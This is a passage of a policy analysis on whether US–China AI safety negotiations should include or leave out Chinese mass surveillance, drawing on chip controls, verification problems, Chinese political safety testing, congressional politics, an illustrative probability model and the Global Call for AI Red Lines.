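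On 30 November Amodei repeated that authoritarian states must not be first to build AI, and rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The next day, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) proposed that the United States pause its AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. The United States would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks safety will take many years, much longer than any lead the United States has. He does not want China to win either, so fear of a Chinese victory does not settle whether to seek a deal.

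Building a lead first could also make an agreement harder to reach. In Gan's basic example, each country expects half of the control over AI if they race, and the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9 of the pause. If the leader expects 55%, the follower expects less from an agreement too, and it stops being worthwhile at month 10.8. At 60%, this happens at month 2.9. A longer lead would also give the leader more time to respond to cheating, but Gan's model does not combine the two effects. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If so, Americans who want a large lead because they fear Chinese surveillance may be giving China a different reason to refuse.

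### Do human rights explain the chip controls?

The United States has used trade restrictions directly against Chinese surveillance. In October 2019 the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its blacklist, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to them. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, and eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the AI developers SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek. The department said the organisations were implicated in the repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities.

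A US sanction that was explicitly about surveillance did not stop the two governments from reaching a trade deal. China objected to the sanction, but its trade negotiators still came to Washington that week. Trump announced the outline of the deal before they left, and the two governments signed it in January 2020.

Today's chip controls are based on more than concerns about surveillance. When the Commerce Department introduced them in October 2022, it listed human rights abuses among its concerns, but after weapons of mass destruction, military planning and autonomous weapons. The department restricts chips mainly according to how powerful they are and where they are going. In January 2025 it announced limits on sales to Switzerland and Poland, neither of which is known as a surveillance state, though the Trump administration dropped the plan that May. In December 2025, Trump decided to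 let Nvidia sell China a better chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue, which suggests that the controls are not mainly meant to protect Uyghurs.

Anthropic's case for tighter chip controls combines surveillance with other concerns. Its policy paper describes surveillance in Xinjiang, Chinese hacking, and the Chinese army's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It adds that a close race would tempt companies in both countries to release models without enough testing. Someone who did not care about surveillance could accept the other arguments and reach the same conclusion about chips.

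Chip controls also do little against the surveillance that already exists. By 2019, police in Xinjiang were using face recognition that ran on chips much weaker than those the United States now restricts. The system that worries Amodei, which would search billions of conversations for disloyalty, would need far more computing power. The human rights case for chip controls may therefore grow stronger as AI improves. For now, if China dismantled its surveillance in Xinjiang, Washington would lose its stated reason for the 2019 blacklisting but keep most of its reasons for withholding Blackwell chips.

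### Inspectors, informers and police computers

Verifying limits on AI development could bring foreign inspectors close to the computers that Chinese security services use. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require every sizeable cluster of AI chips to be in a monitored facility. That would include clusters owned by police forces, so inspectors would need some way to confirm that a police data centre was not training a new model.

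They would not have to approve of its work, since the draft would let a state keep running existing models on its camera footage. But even an inspector who was checking only for training might learn how large a surveillance system was and how the police had connected it. China could ask for an exemption, and the United States might want the same for its intelligence agencies. A large exemption would ruin the agreement, because an exempt data centre could hide a forbidden training run. Restricting the connections between chips would avoid some of the problem.

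Chinese surveillance also weakens whistleblowing and staff interviews, one of the few kinds of verification that could start almost at once. Both depend on people who are willing to talk, and an engineer takes a much bigger risk in reporting a secret training run if the state can track their phone, travel and messages. Lam writes in Global Voices that China has very few independent organisations to check whether technology companies obey the law, so foreign governments could not rely on those either.

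Leaving surveillance out of the treaty would not help that engineer. To make up for the missing informers, Washington would need more inspectors, better hardware, or interviews with Chinese staff abroad. Beijing would have less trouble learning about American companies, because their employees can talk to journalists and outside researchers with less fear of the state. Of the ways surveillance could indirectly obstruct a deal, deterring informers is the one most closely tied to what the Chinese state actually does.

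Enforcing limits on AI could also spread state monitoring, since the draft agreement relies on police, informers and interviews with AI researchers. The drafters concede that it creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they expect less of that risk than if AI development continues on its current course.

Critics can reasonably doubt that governments would give up these surveillance powers once the danger had passed. In China, the Party would gain an international justification for watching its scientists more closely, and Washington would be pressing it to do so. Limits on chips raise this problem much less than limits on research, because a register of data centres does not record what a particular person reads or says. A negotiator worried about state monitoring would therefore do better to control hardware strictly and restrict research as little as possible, although the agreement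 would then become weaker as algorithms improved.

### What counts as a safe model?

An exchange of testing methods would be difficult for a different reason, because Chinese safety tests also check whether a model's answers are politically acceptable. The standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025 list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity and endangering national security, as China Media Project explains. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language their service supports, and update it at least once a month. A company must meet the standards before it can legally launch a model in China.

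One set of sample questions, produced partly by a body that helped draft the standards, shows what "safe" can mean in practice. It tests whether a model treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as a possible form of terrorism. China Media Project also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work instead, while Alibaba's suggested some, along with government initiatives. When asked about democratisation in Taiwan, Zhipu's model denied that any such process existed.

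Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to these standards. So when a Chinese company and an American one both promise a "safe" model, they may have tested for very different things. If the United States recognised a Chinese safety certificate as equal to its own, it would in effect be endorsing political censorship.

The two sides could compare tests for dangerous biology or loss of control and ignore the rest of the list. An American expert can learn how a Chinese laboratory checks whether its models would help someone make nerve agents without accepting how it handles Taiwan. Political content would be a serious obstacle to common certificates or a shared regulator, but only a minor problem for an exchange on a few named dangers.

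### Would Congress or campaigners block a deal?

Members of Congress have shown they will act on Chinese repression. In December 2021 the House voted 428 to 1 for a bill against imports made with forced labour in Xinjiang, and the Senate passed the final version unanimously. Biden signed it, and two years later he still agreed with Xi to start AI talks.

There is little public sign that anyone in Congress has opposed the 2026 talks because of surveillance. Opponents of working with China on AI mostly give other reasons. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban American AI research with Chinese organisations, arguing that American money and data would be used against the United States. A law like that could stop an exchange of testing methods even if nobody objected to it over surveillance.

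Rights groups have not tried to stop the talks either. Even the Human Rights Foundation's warning was about what the talks should cover. Campaigners also have plenty of surveillance to oppose in their own countries. Global Voices reports that democratic governments suspicious of Chinese surveillance tools tend to buy similar ones elsewhere.

This could change if the two governments negotiated a treaty that needed the Senate's approval. Senators who opposed limits on American companies for commercial reasons might cite surveillance in Xinjiang instead. It would then be hard to tell how many senators had voted against the treaty because of the surveillance.

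Until the United States outlaws AI mass surveillance at home, a Chinese negotiator can answer any American demand for a ban by inviting Washington to adopt it first. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute that began when the company sought assurances that the government would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. Amodei points out that American agencies can legally buy personal data from private companies and analyse it in bulk, and he wants Congress to close that gap. He proposes that democracies outlaw AI mass surveillance at home first, then use the precedent to build an international taboo.

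## What would change if surveillance were left out of the talks?

If democracies first built a taboo against AI surveillance among themselves, as Amodei proposes, American negotiators could leave the subject out of their talks with Beijing. How much that would help them depends on how many other conditions must be met before the two governments can agree.

### A worked example

Suppose an agreement on verified limits depends on five conditions. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the conditions above it hold.

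| Condition | Bleak case | Hopeful case |
|---|---|---|
| The two sides settle the surveillance dispute | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Each can check on the other | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Both are willing to accept limits | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| They contain the chip dispute | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Officials on both sides approve the deal | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **Chance of agreement** | **1.9%** | **46%** |
| **Chance with the surveillance dispute removed** | **2.7%** | **66%** |

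The chance of agreement is the product of the five probabilities. In the bleak case, it is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.0189, or about 1.9%. Removing the surveillance dispute changes the 0.7 to 1, which raises the chance to 2.7%. In the hopeful case, the same change raises it from about 46% to 66%.

Removing the surveillance dispute would increase the chance of agreement by a proportional 43% in both the bleak and hopeful cases. If s is the probability of settling the dispute and R is the product of the other four probabilities, the chance of agreement is sR with the dispute and R without it, so the ratio is 1/s whatever the value of R. The absolute gain is R(1 − s), which shrinks as R does. It is 0.8 percentage points in the bleak case, or about one more agreement per 120 negotiations, and almost 20 points in the hopeful case, or about one more per five.

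Removing the surveillance dispute cannot raise the chance of agreement above R, which is 2.7%. Someone who finds 0.7 far too optimistic could put s at 0.1. The chance of agreement would then be 0.27%, and removing the dispute would multiply it by ten, to 2.7%. With s back at 0.7, perfect verification would raise the chance from 1.9% to 6.3%, and so would complete willingness to accept limits. The two together would raise it to 21%. Surveillance would then matter much more, because removing that dispute as well would add another nine percentage points.

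All this assumes that the other four probabilities stay the same when the dispute goes away, which depends on how it goes away. If China stopped monitoring its population, its engineers could report cheating more safely and Americans would have less to fear from a Chinese lead. If verification then rose to 0.35, willingness to 0.4 and approval to 0.6, the chance of agreement would be 5%, almost twice the 2.7% in the table. Merely leaving surveillance off the agenda would bring none of these benefits and could anger senators. If their anger cut the chance of approval from 0.5 to 0.35, the chance of agreement would fall back to its original 1.9%.

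Another reason to expect less than 2.7% is that the last four probabilities assume the governments have already settled the surveillance dispute, and governments that can do that are probably better than average at settling others. Leaving surveillance out of the talks adds the 30% of cases in which they would have failed to settle it. If the other four conditions were half as likely to all be met in those cases, the overall chance would be 2.3%.

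### What omission would gain at each level

| Agreement | Does surveillance come into it? | Who would raise it? | What would omission gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | No | Nobody so far | Nothing, because it is already out |
| Statement of principle | Only if a government proposes a clause on it | A future American president, perhaps under pressure from allies | A quicker text |
| Exchange of testing methods | Indirectly, through political tests and blacklisted companies | American officials who enforce sanctions | A little, if the exchange keeps to named dangers |
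| Verified limits | Not necessarily in the text, but inspectors would have to visit police data centres | US senators and Chinese security agencies | Something, but little while the other obstacles remain |
| Worldwide treaty on red lines | Yes, in most campaigners' lists | UN human rights officials, campaigners and some governments | Easier Chinese consent, but not American consent |

The AI incident channel shows how quickly the two sides can agree on a narrow proposal. Bessent's proposal left out chip controls, and Beijing did not immediately accept it, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Beijing agreed within a week. Leaving out chip controls may well have helped, but leaving out surveillance had no identifiable benefit, since neither side had asked to discuss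 it.

MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that an exchange of testing methods cover hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors such as defective code that could cripple critical infrastructure. Experts can compare tests for all of these without taking a position on policing. Choosing delegates carefully would help keep the talks on these dangers. MacCarthy and Schonander say the 2024 Geneva meeting drifted into politics and trade because the delegations were mismatched.

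Verified limits are the hardest level to judge. Senators could still bring up Xinjiang during ratification, and if all 100 of them voted, 34 could block the treaty.

### Two governments or the whole world

In talks between two governments, nobody else can put a subject on the agenda. The American and Chinese governments both run large intelligence services, and neither has pressed for rules on domestic monitoring. In a worldwide negotiation, by contrast, other states, UN officials and campaigners would help to shape the text.

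Rights advocates are already pressing for red lines on AI outside the US–China talks. Before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, the digital rights group Global Partners Digital asked governments to commit to enforceable red lines. Its *Drawing the Line* (2026) lists biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing among the main candidates. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for red lines and independent verification as AI proposals reached the Human Rights Council, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Neither the group nor Türk has a seat in the US–China dialogue.

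More participants also bring more demands of other kinds. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have called for mandatory tests of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November, participants wanted rich governments, companies and foundations to help poorer countries get computing power through shared regional pools of chips. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states there to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year. None of the demands in that article concerns surveillance, though a Chinese state news agency would be unlikely to dwell on one that did.

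Leaving surveillance out of a worldwide treaty would remove one reason for China to reject or weaken it, but would not address the American objection. In his speech to the UN General Assembly in September, Trump ruled out any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI and promised to encourage the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). As long as that is American policy, R in the worked example is close to zero for any worldwide treaty that includes the United States.

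*Global, selective, or both?* (von Ingersleben-Seip and Mügge, 2026) separates AI problems that need every major power from those that don't by whether the harm crosses borders. A model that could threaten human survival endangers everyone, so people in other countries have a strong interest in how it is developed. A government that monitors its own public spaces too closely harms people at home, so other governments have little incentive to bargain over it. Addressing arms races and the spread of dangerous AI requires all the main AI powers, including China. Norms against surveillance can spread through smaller groups of countries, because each person they protect is a gain.

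This supports a division of labour in which Washington and Beijing work on catastrophic AI risks while other groups of states work on surveillance. Nuclear agreements are already divided in a similar way. Nearly every country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while smaller groups coordinate export rules or intercept suspicious shipments. A state can join one of these arrangements without joining the others.

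The argument is weaker for surveillance technology that is exported. Von Ingersleben-Seip and Mügge themselves see good reason for countries to cooperate on AI surveillance tools that companies sell as online services. China sells a lot of surveillance equipment abroad, so a rule on exports would be a more natural subject for international talks than a rule on the cameras in Xinjiang.

Others see the two kinds of talks as stages. In a Carnegie Endowment essay before the Beijing summit, Scott Singer argued that the United States and China would first need to lay the foundation for a global conversation. If so, a narrow bilateral agreement could shape a later global one, and campaigners who waited for the global talks might find the list of dangers already settled.

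### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is the best example of bundling surveillance with catastrophic risks. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the campaign in September 2025, and more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it. The signatories want governments to agree on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026.

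The campaign's list of possible red lines includes a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance alongside bans on AI in nuclear launch decisions, AI that helps to make weapons of mass destruction, and AI that copies itself without permission. This combination evidently did not deter well-known Chinese figures and organizations from signing. The signatories include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, as well as Yi Zeng, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the AI company Z.ai.

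Their signatures do not show that they would support a binding ban on surveillance. The statement mentions only "systematic human rights violations". Surveillance comes up further down, in the answers to common questions, where the organisers say that they endorse no particular red line and that the answers may not reflect every signatory's views. They also present the surveillance ban as one that UNESCO's members have already adopted, and China accepted the UNESCO text, which had no means of enforcement.

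The organisers have since held six workshops in five countries. In their account, every workshop arrived independently at the same six areas of risk:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive hacking
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

Surveillance is not on this list, which suggests that it was not participants' first concern when they looked for common ground. But it did come up. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that the 76 experts from 16 countries at the December 2025 workshop in London also discussed critical infrastructure, as well as human rights and justice. Under human rights, they considered a ban on using AI to monitor people because of their political beliefs, associations or lawful expression. The ideas in the document gained notable support in the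 discussion groups, though not full consensus.

The London participants also expected geopolitics to limit human rights red lines such as this ban, because many states are not democratic. Some feared that those states would dilute any standard the UN produced. But the participants saw US–China coordination as a prerequisite for any universal red line on loss of control. A strong rule against surveillance might therefore be easier to write without China, while a rule against loss of control would be of little use unless China joined.

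The campaign's own argument also supports leaving surveillance out of the talks. It says red lines are feasible because they are "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". A surveillance ban with inspectors would not meet that description. A petition can combine several red lines because its signatories can each care about different ones, but diplomats would have to separate them before they could write enforceable rules.

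Campaigners against autonomous weapons are already seeking a treaty on that subject alone. At a forum in New York in September 2026, ministers and UN officials urged states to start negotiating one, according to Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Six governments, the UN human rights office, the International Committee of the Red Cross and others sponsored the forum.

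### Acting in parallel

One way to keep the US–China agenda narrow is to drop the idea of a bargain. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment describes an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each government makes its own AI safer because that serves its own security, whatever the other does. Officials and experts then tell each other about new threats and how they test for them. A binding agreement would be welcome, but the approach doesn't depend on one.

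Some of this information could help a rival build better AI, so Sheehan wants to share only methods that add far more safety than capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Washington should want even an adversary to have it. The talks are meant to show each side whether the other understands a danger and has worked seriously to reduce it. Both are hard to fake in a long technical conversation, so neither side is asked to trust the other's promises. If China wanted to talk only to trade safety measures for chips, Sheehan would walk away.

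Surveillance doesn't belong in the talks, because neither side has to approve of the other's political system. Sheehan thinks Americans can learn from China's rules for registering and testing models, even though Beijing first built those rules to control information online and many conflict with American ideas of free speech.

The US and China may already be taking something like parallel action, without either having to offer the other anything. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and available only to approved users. Washington had restricted Anthropic's strongest models partly because it feared Chinese attacks on American infrastructure, and Chinese leaders fear American attacks on theirs.

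Parallel action can produce only measures that each side finds worthwhile on its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, it would bring better tests but no pause. Sheehan accepts that it may not be enough. In the worked example, parallel action avoids the long chain of conditions by giving up the verified limits that the chain leads to.

### Agreeing without shared values

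A more ambitious argument is that countries can agree on practical rules while disagreeing about the principles behind them. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument, and also claims that countries can cooperate on some areas of AI without agreeing on all of them. Yi Zeng, one of its five authors, later signed the *Global Call*.

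The second claim comes from law and philosophy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that judges and citizens often agree on how to decide a case even though they could never agree on a theory of justice. He called this an incompletely theorised agreement. John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for a norm that people with different world views each support for their own reasons. In the case of AI, the Chinese Communist Party might accept a limit on the number of operations used to train a model because a runaway system could threaten its rule, and an American president might accept the same limit to protect American lives and elections.

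Critics of this approach worry that norms without a shared justification will have too little substance to matter, or will fail under pressure. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm with several independent justifications should be more durable than a norm with one. That is plausible as long as each side keeps its own reason. If the Party stopped fearing runaway AI, it would stop supporting the ceiling, and American belief in human dignity would not give it a new reason to continue.

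Their main example is human rights. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they note that Western philosophies and Buddhism differ greatly over the importance of the individual, yet both can support the same human rights norms. They also mention the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but it is a poor guide to agreements between great powers because no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The *Global Call* cites better precedents. Washington and Moscow both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War, and neither text required the Soviet Union to close its labour camps. Different values did not prevent agreement on the convention, but without inspectors to verify compliance, it failed to stop Moscow from running a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining.

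The 2020 paper also argues that people exaggerate the gap in values. Western accounts often wrongly describe China's social credit system as a single national score and can leave out steps such as the Chinese police's 2019 ban on 100 apps that failed to protect users' data. Better information could narrow the surveillance dispute but would not end it, because a government can protect people's data from companies and still read the data itself. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues expect deep disagreements about the individual and the state to remain.

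### The costs of leaving it out

The most obvious worry is that once China had the agreement it wanted, Washington would have less to offer in return for changes in Xinjiang. Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies relied on this kind of leverage. Von Ingersleben-Seip and Mügge suggest instead promoting the norm among willing countries first. That could protect people in those countries, but it would do little for Uyghurs.

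A safety agreement probably would not give Washington much leverage over Chinese policing, though. Threatening to withhold an agreement works only on a government that badly wants one, and Kokotajlo suspects that Chinese leaders do not take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously. Beijing has shown far more interest in chips. If Washington wanted to bargain over surveillance, export controls would give it more leverage, and it could negotiate over them outside the AI dialogue.

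Leaving surveillance out might also reduce public support for a treaty. The experts at the London workshop thought coalitions and persuasive public narratives had to come before effective rules. CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview with Gabriel Wang of the campaign group AI4NGO, describes building such coalitions as one of civil society's main tasks. Human rights groups would have less reason to campaign for a treaty that ignored their main concern, and some might oppose it.

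The American poll that Roussel and colleagues cite suggests that many people already support limits on AI for reasons unrelated to Chinese surveillance. Including a surveillance ban could lose supporters as well as gain them, since American police forces and intelligence agencies would object. Losing their support would matter most for a treaty that needed Senate approval, and hardly at all for an incident channel.

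The hardest objection to answer is that leaving surveillance out could suggest it is acceptable. Global Partners Digital defines red lines as the boundary between harms that better design can reduce and harms that no safeguard can make acceptable. If the two most powerful AI states published a list of forbidden uses that omitted mass surveillance, other governments could conclude that it was permitted.

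Negotiators could reduce that risk by giving the agreement a modest title, such as "Agreement on Loss of Control", and adding a clause that leaves existing human rights obligations untouched. Global Partners Digital argues that red lines only apply rights that international law already protects, so those rights would not depend on an AI treaty. But the protection is weaker in China, which signed the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 and has not ratified it. An American president would therefore also have to keep raising the subject outside the AI talks, as Biden did with Xi at Woodside.

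Including surveillance could also send a misleading signal. Chinese diplomats can already cite UNESCO's Recommendation as evidence that they oppose mass surveillance. A vague clause in a US–China agreement would give them another text to cite, one that the United States had signed.
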